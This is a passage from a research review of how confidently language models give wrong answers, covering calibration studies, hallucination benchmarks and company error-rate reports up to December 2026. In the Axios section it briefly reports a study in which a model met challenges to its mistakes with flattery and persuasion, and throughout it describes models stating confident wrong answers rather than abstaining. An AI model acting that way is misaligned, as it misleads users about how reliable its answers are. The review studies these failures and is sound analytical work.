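### Overconfidence on hard questions

Mei and colleagues were more pessimistic. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions, and found that the models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The models were well calibrated on two older, easier tests, where they were right more than 90% of the time, but poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, where each was right less than 40% of the time.

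Mei and colleagues' finding is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' main result. Mei and colleagues didn't test ordinary models for comparison, so their results show that reasoning models are overconfident, but not that reasoning made them so. The reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested were also overconfident, but less so than their non-reasoning counterparts. One of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, rarely stated a confidence below 55%. A model that never stated a confidence below 55% and was right 40% of the time would overstate its accuracy by at least 15 percentage points on average.

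People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 11 models, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across six sets of questions. In one set, LifeEval, researchers can vary the difficulty precisely by changing how close a guess must be. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within a given number of years. Official life tables supply the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence, but the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they averaged 80.5% confidence, and the true chance was 92.0%.

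The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six others, with an average calibration error of 3.7 points against 15.0. Some of the others were small or old, but DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share a base model and were almost equally accurate, and R1's error was 3.1 points against V3's 12.4. However, a model can work out the chances in LifeEval from general knowledge about mortality. Judging whether it remembers an obscure date correctly is a different task, and Mei and colleagues found R1 and other models overconfident on SimpleQA.

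The studies come closer to conflicting over the effect of longer reasoning. Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. On graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 points and cut calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did. On questions that a model got wrong at every level, where calibration error equals average confidence, confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, much as gpt-oss-20b became confident in a date for John Mylopoulos as it reasoned.

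Yoon and colleagues measured how much calibration improved as a model went from no reasoning to its normal amount. When they forced models to continue by adding "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve further. Both studies are consistent with an early improvement that levels off, and on facts a model can't recall, further reasoning can make its confidence less accurate. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5 on 200 multiple-choice questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard level, and was 0.121 at high effort. Part of the improvement may come from more correct answers, which the Brier score also rewards.

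Having a model critique its reasoning can reduce overconfidence. In Mei and colleagues' study, a model answered 1961, with 75% confidence, when asked what year Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra (the correct year was 1969). The researchers then gave the reasoning to a fresh session and asked it to find flaws. The critique found that the date was based on guesses about the artists' lives, and the confidence dropped to 20%. This method improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

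### Reasoning as a fact-checker

Confidence also matters when a model checks another model's answers. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) gave models a question, a source document and an answer, and asked whether the document supported the answer. In a separate task, the models looked for unsafe text. The researchers scored each case by the token probability of the verdict and flagged those above a threshold.

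A checker that often flags good answers is a nuisance, so the researchers set the threshold to allow false alarms on at most 1% of the good cases. They then counted the share of bad cases the checker still caught:

| Checker | Task | Accuracy, no thinking | Accuracy, thinking | Caught, no thinking | Caught, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B | Unsupported answers | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
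| Lynx-70B | Unsupported answers | 76.4% | 86.5% | 55.9% | 52.7% |
| QwQ-32B | Unsupported answers | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Unsafe text | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |

Thinking made the verdicts more accurate but pushed the scores towards 0 and 1. Suppose a checker may wrongly flag only 1% of good answers, or 10 in 1,000. If it gives 30 of those 1,000 a score of 0.99, the threshold for flagging has to go above 0.99, and the checker misses every bad answer with that score or lower. In one example, the model initially gave a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools a 9% probability of being unsafe. Its reasoning then drifted to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, and the probability rose to 99%.

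How the researchers elicited confidence explains part of this result. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written "the answer should be C", it will give C a high probability because C fits the preceding text. A token probability taken after reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that the reasoning was sound. When Chegini and colleagues instead asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence on the safety task, thinking raised the share of unsafe text it caught from 10.0% to 15.5%, whereas with token probabilities thinking lowered the share from 30.6% to 16.8%. The improvement with stated confidence is in the same direction as the effect Yoon and colleagues found. But stated confidence caught less unsafe text than token probabilities did, with or without thinking, probably because models use only a few round numbers, which leaves no suitable threshold for flagging text.

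Averaging QwQ-32B's token scores with and without thinking avoided the loss. It gave 86.0% accuracy on unsupported answers and detected 58.0% of them, better than either mode alone.

### Calibration in newer models

Some recent models are well calibrated when asked to state their confidence as a number. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and the one human tester, who could use the internet, scored 0.105. A quarter of the questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Models mostly gave 25% confidence on these, which is correct for a blind guess among four options.

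Newer models were not always better, though. Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, did worst at 0.367. A model that claimed complete certainty every time and was wrong on 37% of the questions would score about the same.

A model's average confidence may also depend more on the model than on how often it is right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models to read values from charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time, but GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 98% and Fable 5's was 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also averaged 98% confidence but was right only 84.3% of the time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that when six frontier models guessed authors' ages, the stated confidence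 of five of them gave no useful indication of which guesses were right. That task is odd and offers few clues, so it probably shows the models near their worst.

Training can improve a model's judgment of its own certainty more than reasoning alone. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes calibration training that turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence ones. But researchers were still working on overconfidence in reasoning models in September 2026, when *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposed another remedy.

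### Whether the remaining errors sound more confident

In ordinary use, chatbots rarely give percentages with their answers, so readers judge certainty from the wording. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) claimed in May that AI tools might be hallucinating less but still gave wrong answers in "hyper-confident language". If newer models phrase their errors more confidently, each remaining error could do more harm.

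The article cites no study that measured this. Its main piece of new research appears to be *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, a Yale School of Medicine study in which 47 first-year medical students revised their clinical notes with the help of AI-written ones. Raters scored the quality of the notes but not how confident the wording was, and the study did not compare older and newer models. Axios also describes a Harvard study in which a model responded with flattery and other persuasion when consultants challenged its mistakes. That is evidence of unwarranted confidence, but not of an increase in it.

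Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots* covered 2024 research in which more advanced models gave more right answers but were also more likely to answer wrongly instead of declining to answer. Fortune (2025) reported in March on a Columbia University test of eight AI search tools, which were wrong more than 60% of the time when citing news articles and rarely expressed uncertainty. Both reports concern how often models express doubt at all, and some later models do so more often. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half of the questions, while o4-mini declined almost none.

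Chatbots still often leave out caveats. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact scores whether chatbots communicate uncertainty, so repeating the test could eventually reveal a trend in how often they do.

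Even if a growing share of models' errors are confident, the number of confident errors could be falling. Suppose an older model makes 40 errors in 100 answers and hedges 20 of them. Its successor declines to answer 15 of the questions that led to hedged errors and corrects 5 of the confident errors. It now makes 20 errors, of which 15 are confident. The confident share has risen from 50% to 75%, but the number of confident errors has fallen by a quarter.

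## Benchmark scores from 2025 to December 2026

Experiments can isolate the effect of reasoning, but usually on models that are no longer the best available. Benchmark scores cover the leading models as they come out, but developers change a model's size, data, rewards and reasoning all at once between generations. The scores are therefore better evidence of how far confident errors have fallen than of what caused the fall.

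### The setback of April 2025

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI published the system card for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. It compared them with the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, and o4-mini gave three times as many:

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
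| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

(The last column assumes that the other two are shares of all questions.)

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. It could not fully explain o3's result. It noted that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and said the cause needed more research.

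Out of every hundred PersonQA questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. About 64% of o3's answers were right, compared with about 75% of o1's. The pattern resembles the loss of abstention that Shi and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning on mathematics, but OpenAI disclosed too little about o3's training for outsiders to test that explanation. The comparison shows that a model can reason better than its predecessor and still make more confident errors, but it doesn't show that reasoning raises errors, since o1 is a reasoning model too.

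The result produced dozens of headlines. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, wasn't sure it deserved them, because PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test and he could find no further details about it. On SimpleQA, which anyone can inspect, the error rates of o1 and o3 differed by only seven points. Even that gap is uncertain, because o3's error rate fell from 51% to 46% when OpenAI retested it for the GPT-5 system card.

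Companies also choose the settings for the tests they report. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a disclaimer that the scores "are the maximum at any effort". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI did not always properly explain in the model's system card how it had run its evaluations. A company that reports only its best result can leave out a much higher rate of confident errors at another setting. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 mini's error rate was about 15 points higher at high effort than at low.

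### How AA-Omniscience works

Independent testing avoids some of these problems. Artificial Analysis has run AA-Omniscience on models from all the main developers since November 2025, using the same instructions for each model. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics.

Jackson and colleagues generated the questions with a program built on GPT-5, which drew facts from authoritative sources and reworded or discarded ambiguous questions. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Because many cases have, the program narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on models from several companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. Some questions may therefore have survived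 partly because the models of 2025 happened to get them wrong, which could slightly exaggerate later progress.

The models answer without a search engine or documents. They are told to give only the answer, or to make clear that they don't know, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

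The AA-Omniscience grader treats openly uncertain answers as abstentions. In one of its examples, a model asked which philosopher proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted, although Ginet is correct. An incorrect answer on AA-Omniscience is therefore nearly always a confident error, unlike on many other hallucination benchmarks.

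At launch, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. These are some of the results, with later models for comparison:

| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | just above 0 | 50% |
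| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 87% |

Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores, and the remaining figures follow from those. (The last column ignores partly correct answers.)

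The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so the error rate on all questions is:

$$\text{error rate} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}$$

GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and scored 67 overall, so it was wrong on about 12% of all questions, but it still gave a wrong answer to about 57% of those it didn't answer correctly.

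The error rate fell by a factor of four in 13 months, mostly because accuracy rose. If GPT-5's accuracy had risen to 79% while its hallucination rate stayed at 81%, its error rate would have fallen from 49% to 17%. If its hallucination rate had fallen to 57% with no change in accuracy, its error rate would have fallen only to 35%.

Starting from GPT-5 also makes the improvement look larger, because GPT-5 guessed more than most of its rivals. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude 4.1 Opus, was wrong on 31% of the questions. From that model to Fable 5.2, the error rate fell by a factor of about 2.5, even though the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 57%. On these figures, all of Anthropic's improvement came from higher accuracy.

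### The harder version of October 2026

The 2025 and December 2026 scores come from different versions of the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its published methodology, it removed questions that no longer distinguished between models because nearly every model answered them correctly. It also removed the 600 questions it had published in 2025, which developers could have used in training. It added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong.

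Most models score lower on the new version, and Artificial Analysis attributes this to the change in questions. Suppose a model gets 3,600 of the original 6,000 questions right, gets 1,200 wrong and declines 1,200. If the tester removes 2,000 of the questions the model got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, its net score falls from 40 to 10, and its error rate rises from 20% to 30%, although the model itself hasn't changed.

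Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that calculation excludes questions a model answers correctly. Removing easy questions therefore distorts accuracy, error rates and net scores more than hallucination rates. The new and corrected questions could still affect all four, and Artificial Analysis warns against directly comparing scores across the two versions.

Fable 5.2 would probably have made even fewer errors on the original questions, so the fourfold fall is more likely an underestimate than an overestimate. Errors in the test could also hide progress as models improve. The SimpleQA paper estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions had faulty answers or similar problems. If the same share of AA-Omniscience questions had such problems, up to a quarter of Fable 5.2's apparent errors could be right answers that the grader marked wrong.

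### Knowing more and guessing less

Jackson and colleagues reported results from April 2026 for the original version on the benchmark's website. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, at 33 against GPT-5.5's 20. Gemini's accuracy was not among the top three, so it was at most 56%. With a net score of 33, Gemini was therefore wrong on at most 23% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37%. Gemini answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-5.5, or slightly fewer, but it declined far more of the questions that it would have got wrong.

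GPT-5.5's accuracy was 18 points higher than GPT-5's, but it was no more likely to abstain when it didn't know an answer, and its hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%. Its error rate still fell from 49% to 37% because it had fewer questions left to guess on.

The best scores on each measure have all improved:

| Date and version | Highest accuracy | Highest net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
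|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, original | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 5 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| April 2026, original | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| December 2026, version 1.1 | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon) |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort, which means that when it doesn't answer correctly, it almost always says that it doesn't know or gives a partly correct answer. Its net score was not among the three highest on the board, so it was at most 64. Together with the 4% hallucination rate, this implies an accuracy of at most about 65%. Fable 5.2's accuracy is therefore at least about 14 points higher, but it gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, compared with fewer than 4% for Carbon.

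Which of the two is more useful depends on the cost of an error. The net score suits a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. Under the 90% confidence target that Kalai and colleagues proposed, each wrong answer costs nine points. At that price, Fable 5.2's current answers would earn 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 points per hundred questions, less than it would get by declining them all. Carbon's would score above zero as long as its accuracy was above about 26%. (Fable 5.2 might do better if its instructions stated the penalty.)

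A weak model can have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate in December, 8%, though its name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. Models that small store few facts, so it probably gets its low rate by declining to answer a great many questions. Carbon's rate is more impressive because the model is also highly capable. When Google unveiled it, Martindale (2026) reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that it had narrowly beaten Claude Opus 5.5 in benchmarks.

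The hallucination rate can also rise as a model improves. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly, 12% incorrectly, and 9% partially or not at all. If it learned the answers to that last 9%, it would still get 12% wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%. Neither the hallucination rate nor accuracy alone can show whether confident errors are becoming rarer.

Accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking of models' overall ability, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This partly follows Kalai and colleagues' advice to penalise wrong answers in the main benchmarks. For a model with GPT-5's scores, one more right answer per hundred questions would add about 0.03 points to the index, and one more wrong answer would subtract about 0.08. Guessing would therefore raise the score only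 if the guess was more than about 70% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, that gives no credit for work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

### Long answers with sources

Each answer in AA-Omniscience is a single name, number or date. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations in which they had to explain a subject and cite their sources. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness wants to testify that, the night before the assault, the mechanic said he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away, and the model must explain whether the court can admit this.

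After each answer, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. In law, research and medicine, the models must cite sources for their factual claims. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject in these three subjects and checked up to five claims from each answer, or up to 1,500 per subject.

A judging program based on GPT-5-mini searches for each cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. It first checks whether the source exists, then whether the source supports the claim. Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if it fails either check. In their example, a model claims that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cites the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists but does not support the claim, because SimpleQA uses questions whose answers should not change over time.

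Programming answers rarely cite sources, so there the researchers count the share of answers that use a package, function or option that doesn't exist.

HalluHard's hallucination rate is the share of checked claims, or of programming answers, that fail. It overstates the number of false statements, because a claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. The judge can also be wrong about whether a source supports a claim. In a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

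Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared in later answers. As conversations continued, hallucination rates rose on legal questions but fell in programming conversations, probably because those moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a particular function.

### What web search fixes

Language models with web search can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search. With thinking and web search, it reached 95.1%, a figure Fan and colleagues cite as a reason to build a harder benchmark. Some SimpleQA questions are faulty, so there is little room for further improvement.

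On HalluHard, search helped much less. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
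| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search cut the average rate by half for Claude Opus 4.5 and by less than a third for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly with search for GPT-5.2's legal answers and Claude's programming answers, but these increases could be due to chance.

The results for research questions show which errors search removes. (A claim can fail both checks, since a source that doesn't exist can't support anything.)

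| Model | Source missing or wrong, without search | Source missing or wrong, with search | Claim unsupported, without search | Claim unsupported, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

With search, both models almost stopped inventing references. But about half the time, GPT-5.2 still attributed claims to real papers that did not support them. A search engine returns a paper's title and perhaps a summary, but the details a user asks about may appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model that cannot read the full text can still cite the right paper and fill in the details from memory or by guessing.

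Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers. Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between their rates. If so, Claude's lower rate comes partly from choosing easier sources and partly from reading more carefully, and a researcher who needs the original papers may not get the full benefit.

Stored knowledge still affects the error rate when search is available, because a model has to know what to look for. In their launch announcement for AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which means Model Context Protocol in a software context. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

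Fan and colleagues suggest that better tools could fix much of this, since a model that opens and reads the documents it cites has the information it needs. They expect obscure facts to remain harder because new ones keep appearing. They tested models from late 2025, and newer models may handle documents better.

Fan and colleagues separately tested models on 350 short questions. Some of the art and research questions were about real but little-known works, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others were about works the researchers had invented. Models tended to guess about the little-known works and abstain on the invented ones. The researchers suggest that a little-known paper leaves just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess, while an invented title leaves none.

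### How much of the fall reasoning explains

Models answer AA-Omniscience without search, so search can't explain their improvement on it. Longer thinking at the time of answering explains little either. Fable 5.2 is only two points more accurate at maximum effort than at high effort, but 40 points more accurate than GPT-5 was at launch. Thinking briefly instead of not at all can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-5 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but the GPT-5 that scored 39% was already thinking at high effort. Most of the gain since then must have come from changes in the models themselves.

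Model size is one likely contributor to higher accuracy. Among models whose developers publish their size, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The leading companies generally keep their models' sizes secret, but Elon Musk said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis suggested that this might explain why it ranked first for accuracy in 2025. More recent training data probably mattered less, since fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025.

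When AA-Omniscience launched, many of the models that did best on reasoning-heavy tests did not have the best net scores, which suggests that better general reasoning is not enough to reduce confident errors. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did poorly on AA-Omniscience but well on the Intelligence Index, which then consisted largely of tests in mathematics, science and programming. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model without reasoning training, had a higher net score than Kimi K2 Thinking.

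Models that all reason before answering can also differ greatly in how often they guess. In *Bigger models are not the way* (June 2026), the blogger arrowtsx compared hallucination rates on the original AA-Omniscience, which were 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, although the DeepSeek model has about twice as many parameters. arrowtsx blames training on large amounts of factual text, which supposedly teaches a model to always have an answer, but the scores alone don't support that explanation. A difference in how the models were trained to abstain is at least as plausible, since experiments such as TruthRL have produced differences of this kind by changing only the reward.

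HalluHard allows a closer comparison, because Fan and colleagues tested some models with thinking on and off. These are average hallucination rates across the four subjects:

| Change | Before | After | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking switched on, GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% | −7.0 |
| Thinking switched on, GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% | −5.0 |
| Thinking switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% | +1.0 |
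| Larger model, GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 | 85.1% | 71.8% | −13.3 |
| Newer model, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, thinking off | 71.8% | 58.8% | −13.0 |
| Newer model, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, thinking on | 64.8% | 53.8% | −11.0 |
| Search added, GPT-5.2 with thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% | −15.6 |
| Search added, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% | −29.8 |

On average, thinking reduced errors in both OpenAI models, but less than search or using a larger or newer model did, and it had almost no effect on DeepSeek's. On legal questions, even low-effort thinking cut GPT-5.2's error rate from 46.4% to 28.8%, but the rate rose to 33.5% at medium effort before falling to 25.7% at high effort.

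More effort also produced longer answers. On legal questions, 46.2% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims were unsupported at low effort and 44.8% at high effort. But the researchers extracted more claims from the high-effort answers, so the number of unsupported claims in their sample rose from about 550 to about 650.

The average hallucination rate was 18 points lower for GPT-5.2 with thinking than for GPT-5 without it. Thinking accounts for 5 to 7 of those points and the newer model for the other 11 to 13, depending on which change is counted first. GPT-5.2 without thinking had a lower rate (58.8%) than GPT-5 with thinking (64.8%). Better reasoning training may have contributed to the newer model's share, since it can also affect the answers a model gives without thinking.

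## Error rates in real use: company data, audits and court records

Benchmark designers pick difficult questions, so their results don't show how often people get a false claim in ordinary use. People ask chatbots about recipes and tax returns as well as Privy Council cases, and the chatbots can usually search the web. AI companies can sample these conversations, but they are grading their own products. Independent checks come from journalists, fact-checkers and courts, who see only a small and unusual selection of answers.

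### OpenAI's test on ChatGPT conversations

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published error rates for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web. A second language model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI gave these figures for four models:

| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
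|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

The first two are reasoning models, and the other two are faster models that answer most ChatGPT questions. In the older generation, the reasoning model, o3, did no better than the fast one, with major errors in 22.0% of responses against 20.6%. In the newer generation, the reasoning model had less than half as many responses with a major error as the fast one. Reasoning alone can't explain that difference, since o3 reasoned too. OpenAI's training against hallucination, which also covered browsing, may have worked better in a model that reasons, but the two GPT-5 models differ in too many ways to be sure.

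gpt-5-thinking did not reach its lower error rate by saying much less. The figures imply that an average o3 response contained 7.7 correct claims and about 1.1 wrong ones, while an average gpt-5-thinking response contained 7.2 correct claims and about 0.3 wrong ones.

The same two models differed far less on SimpleQA. In the ChatGPT test, gpt-5-thinking had 78% fewer responses with a major error than o3, but on SimpleQA, without the web, its error rate was 40%, compared with 46% for o3. Browsing is only part of the reason, because when OpenAI asked both models for biographies and for detailed answers about places and concepts, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 whether browsing was on or off. In a long answer, a model can leave out a date it would probably get wrong, but a SimpleQA question may ask for that date.

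All these figures depend on the grader. For the ChatGPT test, OpenAI had people check claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader's verdicts 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

The 25% of claims on which the grader and people disagreed can't come from the same mix of claims as the 4.5% error rate. If the grader marks 4.5% of claims wrong and people mark fewer wrong, they can disagree on at most 9%. The check probably included many disputed claims or many answers from weaker models, so it doesn't establish how accurate the grader is on gpt-5-thinking's typical claims. A grader that is equally strict with every model would still rank them correctly, so the ratios between models are more trustworthy than the percentages.

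OpenAI's description of the test also doesn't mention hedging. Some of the false claims may have come with a warning, in which case they were not confident errors.

### The figures change in December 2025

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. OpenAI again used prompts modelled on ChatGPT conversations and a grader with web access, and AIgazine reported these results:

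| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tests. Between August and December, the share of its claims that were wrong fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error. It also updates its models after release, but an update is unlikely to have moved the two rates so far in opposite directions.

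In the December test, GPT-5.2 was about a fifth more reliable than the original GPT-5. Comparing GPT-5.2's error rate of 5.8% with GPT-5's 4.8% would suggest the opposite, but those figures come from different tests. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so errors did not fall with every release.

### Errors per claim and errors per response

The newsletter writer karozieminski, summarising OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), reported that individual claims from GPT-5.5, the next large release, were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses were only 3% less likely to contain a mistake. The first figure almost certainly describes a 23% fall in the share of wrong claims, because if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already right, 23% more would take the total above 100%.

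A longer answer has more places to go wrong, and LeCun's formula works for claims as well as tokens. If a share $e$ of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a response with $n$ claims has a $1 - (1-e)^n$ chance of containing at least one error. Suppose an older model makes seven claims per response and gets 5% of them wrong. Its successor gets 3.85% wrong, which is 23% fewer, but makes nine claims:

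| Model | Claims per response | Claims wrong | Responses with an error | Right claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 7 | 5% | 30.2% | 6.65 | 0.35 |
| Newer, same length | 7 | 3.85% | 24.0% | 6.73 | 0.27 |
| Newer, longer answers | 9 | 3.85% | 29.8% | 8.65 | 0.35 |

If answers had stayed the same length, the share of responses with an error would have fallen from about 30% to 24%. The two extra claims in each response cancel nearly all of that drop. The reader gets two more correct facts per response and as many false ones as before.

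karozieminski explains GPT-5.5's result this way, and it fits the model's behaviour on AA-Omniscience, where The Decoder attributed its gain over GPT-5.4 mostly to better recall and only slightly to fewer hallucinations. But longer answers aren't the only possible cause, because real errors cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the employer and the publications all wrong. Suppose 10 responses in 100 contain three errors each, and a new model corrects one error in seven of them. Wrong claims fall from 30 to 23, again by 23%, yet the same 10 responses still contain an error.

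The measure that matters depends on how someone uses the answer. Fewer errors per claim help a person who wants one date from a response, but GPT-5.5 was hardly an improvement for a lawyer who signs the whole text and needs every claim to be right.

### Conversations that users had flagged

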